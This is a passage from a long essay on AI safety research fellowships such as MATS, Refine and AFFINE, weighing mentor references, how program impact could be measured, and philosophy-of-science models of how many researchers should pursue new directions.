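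A standard form would make it easier to compare fellows from different streams, and could help those whose mentors are too busy or too little known to make calls for them. It would also make mentors comment on independence, which they might leave out of a letter about a successful project. But the halo effect in mentors' existing evaluations suggests that a form with four scores might contain little more information than one with a single overall score. Mentors might also give higher scores once they knew that a low score could keep a fellow from getting a job.

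Finding out which mentors are well calibrated would take years. MATS planned for almost as many mentors as fellows in the summer of 2026, so the average mentor had little more than one fellow to evaluate. Even with three cohorts a year, a mentor would need several years to make 15 or 20 predictions that MATS could compare with what the fellows went on to do. MATS could get results sooner by pooling many mentors' predictions, but these would show only how accurate mentors are on average.

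The form could also ask whether the mentor would want the fellow funded for a project the mentor thinks is mistaken. A funder considering an original idea would learn more from that answer than from a rating of the fellow's speed.

### How good are these judgments?

The ratings of 60 junior researchers that Laura Thomas-Walters cited come from *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023). Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, wrote the post to persuade newcomers not to take rejection so seriously, because he had met people who gave up on AI safety after MATS turned them down. A senior researcher who wished to remain anonymous sent him the ratings after reading the post.

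The researcher listed people they had met before 2021 and kept the 60 who had been junior at the time and already wanted to work on AI safety. For each person, the researcher guessed how promising they had seemed when they met, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after searching online for what they had done since. The average rating rose by only 0.05 points, so the first impressions were, on average, neither too harsh nor too kind.

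The individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, which is fairly large given that most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. If the old and new ratings had the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation of *r*, the variance of the changes would be 2*s*²(1 − *r*). Ratings spread evenly over 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which gives a correlation of only about 0.25. If a few extreme ratings raised the standard deviation to 1.5, the correlation would be nearly 0.6. So the first impressions contained some information, but perhaps not much.

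The researcher initially missed the two people who turned out strongest. They also found that people with high first ratings mostly kept them or slipped a little, while those with low ratings varied much more and tended to rise. They expected this pattern because extreme first impressions are partly luck.

These numbers don't measure how accurate mentors' references are. The researcher's first impressions usually came from a single meeting, while a mentor sees a fellow work for months and should judge considerably better. The researcher also reconstructed the old ratings from memory. Knowing how someone turned out could easily have pulled the remembered impression towards the present one, which would make the first meetings look more informative than they were. But some people improve, so a change in their rating doesn't mean the first one was wrong.

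Mentors can be uncertain even about people they have worked with closely. Beth Barnes, who has mentored at MATS, told Chan that she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She mainly wanted to know how fast a person would grow, which is harder to assess than what they can already do. People's performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. If the same is true of fellows, a mentor who was too busy to meet with a fellow may write a weaker reference partly because the fellow got too little attention.

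Barnes had been the subject of such judgments herself. One AI lab discussed firing her because people weren't excited about her work, and twice a manager who could have kept working with her chose not to. She later led the evaluations project that became METR. A funder who called one of those managers at the time might well have turned her down.

### Vouching for the work or for the person

Mentors may vouch most convincingly for work they understand, which would favor fellows who extend their mentor's agenda. A mentor has usually seen the fellow work only on a project within that agenda and can explain why the next step matters. If the fellow proposes work in another area, an honest mentor has to say they don't know whether it is good. A busy grantmaker with two similar applications will probably prefer the one whose reference covers both the person and the project.

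The $167,480 grant fits this account, since Burns was recommending people who wanted to extend his own paper. Many of the grants Zhang and colleagues list for former MATS fellows fit it too, including $48,084 to Bilal Chughtai for a project Nanda supervised. But fellows often applied for these grants to finish work they had begun at MATS, so most of the grants would have funded extensions of earlier work no matter who wrote the references.

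Hoogland's experience suggests the opposite. Hubinger's knowledge of him from mentoring was useful even though Hoogland had left the stream's agenda. Kosoy's references likewise helped secure funding for an agenda that the grantmaker couldn't assess. A funder who trusts a researcher can let them choose the question and expect them to notice if the idea is failing.

This second kind of reference should also be more reliable, because the mentor has seen whether the fellow abandons bad ideas, checks results and works without prompting. The researchers in the study by Baig, Joren and Benton agreed about proposals little more often than chance, so a funder who asks one mentor about an unfamiliar idea may learn mostly about that mentor's taste.

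A grantmaker could ask the mentor about the fellow and someone else about the idea. Linchuan Zhang similarly consulted two people when evaluating a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology, asking an academic for frank feedback and then checking the reasoning with a researcher outside academia. The Long-Term Future Fund also tended to approve a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, so an unusual project could get money without winning over everyone.

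None of this helps people who have no mentor. MATS rejects the great majority of its applicants, who also miss the chance to earn a reference from a MATS mentor. If funders rely on such references, mentors' preferences in choosing fellows will affect who gets independent funding a year later. People whose ideas fit no existing stream could miss both the fellowship and the later funding.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers are leaving for other work, and that they wanted to preserve a place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction. It also says that grantmakers rarely know an area well enough to be convinced of promising ideas that others have overlooked. EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, about $1 million in initial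 funding, and grants typically below $150,000. More time per application should make the new fund less dependent on references, but its staff will still have to evaluate many ideas outside their expertise.

### Evidence that could separate the two

A funder could test these accounts with its own records if it noted whether each mentor praised the fellow, the project or both, and whether the project extended the mentor's agenda. If endorsements favor extensions, fellows who propose to leave the agenda should get funding less often than those who stay with it and whose mentors think equally well of them. If endorsements give fellows the freedom to leave, the two groups should get funding at similar rates.

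The records would not include fellows who never proposed their most original idea because they expected their mentor not to support it. To find them, the funder could ask each applicant what they would work on if they were guaranteed a year's salary. If many named a project other than the one in their application, approval rates alone would make the system look more open than it is.

An experiment on Lightcone Commons could show how much the references themselves matter. On this new funding platform, started by Habryka, evaluators rank projects and funders decide which evaluators to follow. It expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and has imported almost all of the Long-Term Future Fund applications cleared for sharing. Half of the evaluators could rank the independent research projects with the references, and half without them. If the references mostly raised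 the rankings of projects that extend mentors' existing work, mentors would be helping their own agendas. If they raised projects with unfamiliar ideas at least as much, a good reference would be one of the more useful things a mentor could give a fellow with a new idea.

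## Can the results of the two models be compared?

The obvious comparison sets MATS's 10% of alumni who became founders against Refine's zero new agendas from five participants. These figures count different things. MATS counts founders whether or not they pursue a new research question, while Conjecture counted only radically different agendas. Applying both measures to both programs gives a very different impression:

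| Measure | MATS, alumni from before 2025 | Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Helped start an organization | About 27 of 270 | 2 of 5 |
| Started a new agenda | Up to 2 among the clear cases, with most alumni unexamined | 0 of 5, or 1 on a generous reading |

This comparison doesn't show that Refine was better at producing founders either. Its observed rate was four times that of MATS, but two out of five is compatible with any true rate from about 5% to 85% (two-sided 95% interval). The programs also share a success, Timaeus, which had Jesse Hoogland from MATS and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel from Refine.

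### How much can five people show?

Suppose each Refine participant had a 10% chance of creating a new agenda, which would be an excellent rate. A cohort of five would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of producing none.

None of Refine's five participants succeeded, which is compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, with a true success rate as high as about 45%. If each participant's chance of success is *p*, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.45.

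Refine's result of no new agendas from five participants is also consistent with a very low success rate. If two of MATS's roughly 270 earlier alumni started new agendas, the rate is 0.7%, and a group of five with that rate would produce none 96% of the time. At a rate of 10%, an organizer would need 29 participants, or about six cohorts the size of Refine's, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

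These calculations assume that participants succeed or fail independently. But all five Refine participants had the same mentor and the same improvised introduction to the field. One bad decision by Adam Shimi could have held them all back, so in that respect Refine was a single trial of the model.

One person who had discussed the results with Shimi thought he had judged Refine too harshly. They expected even a program that did everything right to produce few genuinely new directions, and most successes to be variations on current approaches. Another commenter suggested asking established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. Evaluators would probably count more successes this way, but participants would again have to convince people who already have agendas.

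MATS says it has supported more than 630 researchers, about 126 times as many as Refine. A program that large will probably have a few impressive alumni even if its success rate is very low.

### Different people and different amounts of time

The programs would be hard to compare even if they were the same size, because they admit different people. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, an offer rate below 6%. A program that selective should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. PIBBSS increasingly recruits experienced scientists, so if its fellows start more new agendas per person than MATS fellows do, their earlier careers may be the reason.

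Kidd ran into this problem when comparing MATS with SPAR, a part-time remote program that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round. He would have bet that MATS participants had much more research impact on average, but he acknowledged that a difference could have plenty of other explanations. He suggested following the alumni of several programs, including PIBBSS, over time.

The results also depend heavily on how long evaluators wait. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists at least one publication for 57 (76%) of the 75 fellows whose latest program was the summer 2024 cohort or its extension, and for 12 (14%) of the 87 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort. The earlier fellows had about two years to publish and the winter fellows about six months, so the gap is weak evidence of which cohort was better. New agendas presumably take longer to produce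 than papers, yet Shimi judged Refine a few weeks after it ended.

MATS's figures for alumni careers also cover different periods. MATS previously reported that 80% of pre-2025 alumni were working in the field, and it now reports 75% for pre-2026 alumni. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that MATS has become less effective.

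Some programs don't aim for anything evaluators could count, as AFFINE's organizers acknowledge in *AFFINE a retrospective*. Counting new agendas would eventually be informative about AFFINE, but it would mean judging the seminar by something its organizers didn't expect it to produce in a month.

### The audit of 17 programs

Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit shows that there is little published evidence on what fellowships achieve. She counted how many of 17 programs, including MATS, PIBBSS, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows program, had published certain basic information.

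| What the program published | Programs |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 of 17 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 of 17 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 of 17 |
| Caveats about method next to the main figure | 2 of 17 |

Thomas-Walters used AI to search for the figures, then checked each one against the program's website. She could see only public information, so some programs may have done better evaluations privately. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. These may well have helped the funder decide on grants, but outsiders can't check whether they included a comparison group.

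She also noticed that the programs with the most money tended to share the fewest details. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define those roles or say how many graduates it had. AI Safety Camp, with far less money, had commissioned and published an outside assessment. Kidd thought the camp did this because its fundraising had mostly failed, while better-funded programs had little reason to. If he is right, the camp was open more because it needed to persuade donors than because it was more committed to evaluation.

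Kidd first said that an independent analysis wouldn't necessarily be better than Coefficient Giving's. After another commenter objected, he agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, but said the team would need people who understand AI safety strategy and that such people are hard to hire. That expertise matters more for judging whether an agenda is new and worthwhile than for finding out whether someone has a job.

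He also defended MATS's goal, which is mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if they would eventually have got there without it. Thomas-Walters replied that MATS could compare how long its participants take to get their first job with how long similar people who weren't admitted take.

Kidd cited *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* as evidence that MATS made a difference. It is based on the 2024 survey, in which alumni gave their own judgments of what would have happened without the program. He quoted Hoogland, who said that something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year." This claim is more modest and more believable than the one in the team's 2023 funding proposal.

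Hoogland's answer is also relevant to Thomas-Walters's question about jobs. If a fellow takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have taken, the field hasn't gained a researcher. Similarly, if someone else would soon have developed the same agenda, a program's contribution is the time saved. That can still be valuable, particularly if dangerous AI is only a few years away, but it is a smaller effect than creating an agenda nobody else would have thought of.

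Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. It doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026.

### Why MATS doesn't want a lottery

One commenter on the audit suggested that MATS run a single application round in which it chose at random among its best applicants. MATS could then follow the applicants it admitted and those it rejected for several years. Since chance would decide who got in, the two groups should be similar in talent and motivation, and later differences between them would mostly be due to the program.

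Kidd didn't think the results would justify the drawbacks. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts, and he worried about wasting the best mentors' time on slightly weaker fellows. Mentors might also object to fellows they hadn't chosen. He also said MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and field-defining research, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

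How much harm a lottery would do depends on how well the present process picks the best people. MATS found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. This suggests that the ranking of closely matched applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery among them would do little harm. But the analysis covers only people who got in, and mentors may learn a lot from interviews and work tests that isn't in the application data.

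Kidd suggested a quicker measure: having a panel of experts assess fellows' research at the end of the program. This could work for judging whether a project was done competently, but would be less reliable for judging whether an unfamiliar question was worth asking, since alignment researchers often disagree about which proposals are promising.

### Applicants who just missed

Thomas-Walters's proposed comparison of applicants just above and just below the admission line doesn't require a lottery. Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. People who scored 69 and 71 are probably about equally able, but only those who scored 71 get the fellowship. If 80% of the people just above the line work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 60% of those just below it, the fellowship probably caused much of the difference. In this method, called a regression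 discontinuity design, statisticians estimate how outcomes change with the score on each side of the line, then measure the jump at the line. Programs already have old application scores, and researchers could find most people's jobs online, although programs might need applicants' consent to use their data this way.

This answers most of Kidd's objections to a lottery, because no mentor would have to take anyone they didn't want. Researchers could also start with cohorts from several years ago, so they wouldn't have to wait for results.

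MATS would still be an awkward place to try it. On the empirical track, its central process for summer 2026 used a numerical cutoff that let roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score apply to streams. But streams almost never ranked people near the bottom of that group, so applicants just above the cutoff, like those just below it, had almost no chance of becoming fellows. Comparing them would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship.

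The 63 people on the waitlist would make a better comparison group, because at least one stream wanted each of them but they didn't get an offer. Ideally, researchers should compare them with fellows admitted to the same stream, since a fifth-place ranking from a popular mentor may mean something quite different from one from an obscure mentor.

Many applicants who don't get in also apply again. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before, and they made up 86 of the 188 people ranked by at least one stream. Some people in a comparison group will therefore become MATS fellows later, and others will join a different fellowship. Researchers who keep them in the group will underestimate the fellowship's effect. Removing them would take out some of the most persistent people and could make the fellowship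 look more effective than it is.

Despite these problems, researchers could probably get a useful estimate of the effect on careers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 80 people in each group. Two waitlists the size of MATS's would be enough for this simple comparison. A discontinuity design would need more people, which is why Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programs.

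New agendas are much harder to study this way because they are rare. If a fellowship doubled someone's chance of starting one from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect. With 63 people per waitlist and three cohorts a year, MATS would take more than 12 years to supply the comparison group. Even pooling every program might not be enough. Weronika Żurek expects about that many people to finish research fellowships in all of 2026, and most of them were probably not close to an admission cutoff.

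Applicants near the admission cutoff may also be the wrong people to study. Someone who helps select participants for ML4Good, another AI safety training program, said that a course for 15 people is mostly run for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without help, so a program may make more difference to people near the admission cutoff. This is a good argument about jobs, but it is less convincing for new agendas, because someone who could easily get a job might still need a fellowship's free time and colleagues to develop an original idea.

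Near-miss studies also wouldn't show which model is better, because a study of MATS would measure its effect on people who nearly got into MATS, while a study of PIBBSS would measure its effect on a different group. Another commenter suggested randomly assigning applicants to different programs. Two programs could do this with people who would accept a place at either, as long as mentors agreed to accept whoever was assigned to them. Everyone in the study would get a fellowship, which makes random assignment easier to defend.

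New agendas would still be too rare to compare, but the programs could check whether each person was working two years later on a question they had formulated themselves. Experts could judge this from papers and research plans without knowing which program the person had attended. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other were working on their own questions, about 42 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

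## How many newcomers should start new directions?

Even if a trial showed which program produces more original researchers, we still wouldn't know how many of them the field needs. One more person starting a new agenda may add a lot when nearly everyone works on the same few, but if everyone already has their own agenda, the field may gain more from someone willing to help with an existing one. Philosophers of science treat this as a problem of dividing labor, and their models help clarify what people in alignment disagree about.

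### Kitcher's model

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all agree that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all choose it, and they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have had a better chance if some of them had built models.

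This can happen because each extra person on an approach usually helps less than the one before. Kitcher describes an approach's chance of success with n people as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited people and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. When k is the same for both approaches, splitting the workforce is more likely to be worthwhile if the workforce is large, k is high, or the two values of p are similar.

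In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this stubborn minority, even if the evidence at the time favored the majority.

### An example with 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. If n of them work on an established approach, its chance of success is 0.5(1 − 0.97^n). If n work on a new approach, its chance is 0.2(1 − 0.9^n), which has a lower ceiling but gets close to it with fewer people. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two approaches could not both succeed, but here they succeed or fail independently.

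If all 100 people work on the established approach, it has about a 48% chance of success. If 80 people work on it, its chance is still about 46%, and the other 20 give the new approach about an 18% chance. The chance that at least one approach works is then 1 − (0.544 × 0.824), or about 55%.

| People on the new approach | Chance of success if its ceiling is 20% | Chance of success if its ceiling is 2% |
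|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 47.7% |
| 20 | 55.2% | 46.6% |
| 50 | 51.2% | 40.3% |

If the new approach is good, the exact split hardly matters, since sending anywhere from 15 to 30 people gives about 55%. But if its ceiling is only 2%, sending 20 people is slightly worse than sending nobody. Sending three or four is then best, but gains less than a tenth of a percentage point.

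Nobody knows a new approach's ceiling in advance. In this example, sending 20 people to a new approach gains 7.6 percentage points if its ceiling is 20% and loses 1.0 if its ceiling is 2%. Sending them is worthwhile if the chance of the higher ceiling is more than about one in eight. So a funder may not need much confidence in a new direction to justify trying it, provided the established approach already has plenty of people. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for any alignment agenda.

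One or two of the 20 people could start the new approach and the others could join them, much as researchers at Timaeus joined an agenda that came mostly from Daniel Murfet. So a field could put a fifth of its researchers on new directions without asking a fifth of its newcomers to invent one.

Some approaches also need a critical mass, which Kitcher represents with a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. If an approach on this curve needs 20 people to reach its ceiling, two people get less than 3% of the way there, compared with 19% in the example above. One person who leaves a crowded approach to start such an approach therefore achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a lab director who changes direction and takes the graduate students along. A MATS mentor can do the same by bringing several fellows to a new question at once. Mentor-led fellowships may therefore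 be good at building up a young agenda, even if they are poor at finding one.

Kitcher also asks whether selfish scientists would divide their labor well. Suppose each successful approach earns one prize, which goes to a random person working on it. A crowded approach then gives each person a smaller chance of winning, and the 100 researchers in the example would end up with 70 on the established approach and 30 on the new one, close to the best split. But newcomers to alignment get most of their rewards long before anyone knows which approach works. The papers, references and jobs they need are usually easier to get in an established agenda, so we can't expect self-interest to lead to a similarly good split.

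### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's model, researchers already know which approaches exist. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated researchers who have to find them. Each square on a 101 by 101 grid represents one way of studying a topic, and its height represents the importance of what a researcher would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills. The researchers start on flat ground and can see only the squares next to them.

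Followers move towards squares that others have visited and found to be higher, while mavericks prefer unvisited squares. Groups of ten followers never found both peaks, but groups of ten mavericks found both 99% of the time. A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the important squares on average, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks had helped followers who were stuck.

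A community of only mavericks did best. But a real maverick can't borrow as many methods or as much equipment from others and so needs more resources. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore favored many followers with a few mavericks, though they did not say how many mavericks. If the result held for alignment, a few small programs like AFFINE could make the hundreds of fellows in mentor-led programs more productive too.

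It depended on a programming error, however. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found that followers would move to a visited square of equal height, when they should have moved only to a higher one. A follower on flat ground took one step, then returned to the square it had just left. Most followers spent the whole simulation moving back and forth between two squares.

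Once Alexander and colleagues had corrected this, the mavericks added their own discoveries but no longer helped the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the important squares by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. In another comparison, 100 researchers who ignored everyone else's work explored 67% of the important squares within 200 rounds, compared with 37% for 100 mavericks, who avoided other people's work, and 23% for 100 followers.

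Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes in which the value of one part of an approach depends on its other parts. Learning from other researchers sped up progress when similar approaches had similar values, but made no difference to the results when similar approaches could have completely unrelated values. Since researchers can't see their landscape, they can't know in advance which advice applies to them.

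They also point out that mavericks could do badly if researchers sometimes misjudge an approach, because mavericks would avoid good directions that others had wrongly dismissed. That could easily happen in alignment, given how little the researchers from MATS and Constellation agreed about which proposals were promising. Some newcomers might do more good by reopening an abandoned direction than by looking for an untried one.

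Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, objected instead that followers in the 2009 model often repeat other people's discoveries, which count for nothing the second time, so it is not surprising that mavericks do better. Thoma replaced the followers with "extractors", who work close to the best existing discoveries without repeating them. The model also has "explorers", who try to get as far from other people's work as they can.

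Mixed groups did well in this version if researchers could see and move far enough. With 40 researchers and a range of ten squares, a group with 40% explorers found 42% of everything of value within 50 rounds, compared with 25% for groups with only extractors and 20% for groups with only explorers. But when researchers could move only to a neighboring square, groups of explorers did best early on, partly because the explorers' trails enclosed the extractors. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, concludes that the division of labor helps more when scientists are flexible about their next topic and know about work unlike their own.

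This suggests that a field with more explorers should also make it easier for others to follow them. A fellow who knows only one stream's methods may be unable to join a promising new agenda. Mixing fellows from different streams, as MATS does, and peer teaching, as at AFFINE, could help.

However, flexibility can lead to crowding. When Thoma let extractors see and move across the entire landscape, they all went to the hill with the best discovery so far and left much of the other hill unexplored. Interpretability's large share of one MATS cohort may have had a similar cause, although MATS's allocation of places also contributed.

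In most of the mixed groups with a medium range, explorers made less valuable discoveries on average than extractors, even though the groups needed explorers. Thoma therefore suggests extra rewards for novelty. In alignment, a funder could reward novelty by accepting a lower chance of success from people who leave the established agendas.

None of these simulations gives a percentage that alignment should adopt. Thoma's explorers always learn an approach's exact value after one step, while a newcomer can spend a year on an idea and still not know its value. Pöyhönen (2016) found in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* that a mix of search strategies helped only when the problems were difficult enough. Alignment problems probably are, so the models give some support to having people explore less crowded approaches, but very little guidance on how many people should do so.

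### How many approaches does alignment need?

Adam Shimi wanted far more approaches, partly because of how he reads the history of science. When he launched Refine, he argued that the answer in difficult fields often comes from evidence revealed by many different approaches, which someone may put together only at the end.

In Kitcher's terms, Shimi thinks the existing approaches have low ceilings. He also disputes that a failed approach has no value, as in the example with 100 researchers. If failed approaches usually leave something useful behind, even the one with a 2% ceiling could justify assigning 20 people to it. Whether they do is hard to check in alignment, because nobody can tell which pieces were useful until someone has a solution, or at least a large part of one.

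Roman Leventov questions how much another approach would add to those the field already has. In the discussion below *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, he put the best number of approaches at five to seven, or even fewer, given limited resources and little time. He expects developers to apply several approaches to the same AI system, each capturing part of what people value. He thinks that any three or four scientifically sound approaches would together capture nearly all of it, and that most researchers should therefore help existing approaches mature.

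Leventov's numbers are plausible if each approach covers much of what the others miss. If each covers half of what remains, for example, three cover 88%, four cover 94% and seven cover 99%. But if they all fail on systems more capable than the people supervising them, another with the same weakness won't help. Leventov gave no measurement of how much the current approaches cover. He also limited his argument to alignment itself, and wanted as much originality as possible in related areas such as information security and governance.

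Ryan Kidd replied that he disagreed with Shimi less strongly than Leventov did, because he saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms. By late 2025, he was arguing in *AI safety undervalues founders* that many existing agendas could absorb more people and still produce high returns. His examples included AI control, interpretability, governance and unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model).

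Kidd's claim is about how quickly returns diminish. In the worked example, the hundredth person on the established approach adds only 0.07 percentage points to its chance of success. If returns diminish more slowly, with 0.99 in place of 0.97, that person adds 0.18 points. The best split still puts 20 people on the new approach, because the first few people there add much more than the last few on the established one. So even if Kidd is right that existing agendas have plenty of room, the field could still have too few people on new ones.

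Oliver Habryka replied that large organizations such as Anthropic could already absorb plenty of people, but he doubted that the applied safety work there had made AI much safer. He was questioning how much the crowded agendas could achieve at most, which can be little even if they have useful work for thousands of people.

Kidd also said that if the field lacks ideas, it should take a "hits-based approach", making many attempts and expecting a few to succeed. He suggested prizes for ideas, more incubators like Refine, and reaching out to people outside AI safety. The important unknown is how often an attempt works. Suppose one newcomer in 50 starts an agenda that others want to join. At the $50,000 that PIBBSS paid for a six-month affiliate position, 50 attempts would cost $2.5 million, which is little compared with the $160 million grant to Resolution. If the rate were one in 500, each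 new agenda would cost $25 million and take 250 person-years of work. Refine produced none in five attempts, which is compatible with either rate.

Probably only a small share of newcomers try to start new directions today. AFFINE's first seminar and PIBBSS's winter cohort have about 50 places in total, while Weronika Żurek expected 2,000 or more people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Some mentors elsewhere also let fellows choose their own question, but even if the number of people starting new directions were several times what these two programs admit, it would be well under a fifth of the total.

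### What if AI does the research?

AFFINE's organizers think progress in AI makes people who can find new directions more valuable. AI is already very good at well-specified problems whose answers a computer can check, as in coding and technical mathematics. The organizers expect it to keep improving faster at research within a settled frame than at finding the frame, so they expect progress to depend on people who can work out what to ask. Some employers likewise expect to need more Connectors as AI takes over experiments.

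AI's record in mathematics strongly supports the part about settled frames. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A mathematician working on a well-known conjecture knows what would count as a solution, which most alignment researchers don't. But when a theorist turns part of alignment into a precise conjecture, AI may now be able to settle it quickly.

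This could greatly increase the value of a new approach. Suppose AI labor could take any well-specified approach to its ceiling. The established approach in the example would then have a 50% chance of success without any of the 100 researchers. Adding five independent approaches with ceilings of 20% each would raise the overall chance to 84%. If their ceilings were 2%, it would rise only to 55%. When labor is plentiful, the field runs short of good approaches, and adding many poor ones does little to make up for that.

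The same record gives less support to the idea that AI can't leave a frame. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well efficient algorithms can approximate the solutions to hard problems. The release included a version written for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. People had posed the question, but AI found a way to answer it that experts had not. Finding a good question may take different abilities, but this result makes it harder to assume that AI will lack them for long.

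AI is also doing more of the research at AI companies. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's estimate for August 2026, which is based on ratings from its own models. The share was below 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and leading work doesn't necessarily include choosing the research direction. The estimate covers AI development in general, so the share could be quite different in alignment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one.

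If AI can soon propose good research directions too, newcomers who trained to find them may no longer be needed for that work. AI can already write research proposals, including those that the MATS and Constellation researchers rated, but it was still worse than people at judging proposals.

Leventov anticipated much of this in 2023. He thought that if AI companies automated science, AI systems would produce far more research than people in several areas of alignment. He expected that people would still have to understand the results and find their weaknesses, so he wanted programs to train people more to critique research than to produce it. Kidd thought the distinction was less clear, since two AI systems that generate research might also look for flaws in each other's work.

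AFFINE's organizers would answer that people find it very hard to judge intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. If so, trying to start a new direction could be good training even for someone whose idea fails, because it would better prepare them to notice when an AI's proposal avoids the hard part of the problem. Leventov's critics might learn the same skill by finding flaws in existing agendas, which would be easier to teach in a few months, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

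Kidd estimates that a Connector takes one to two years to develop, while Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A newcomer who starts now could finish just as AI becomes better at proposing directions, and would have lost a year or two that might have gone into useful experiments. But at about the same time, AI companies will probably have to decide which AI-written alignment proposals to trust, and they will need people who have thought hard about what the problem is.
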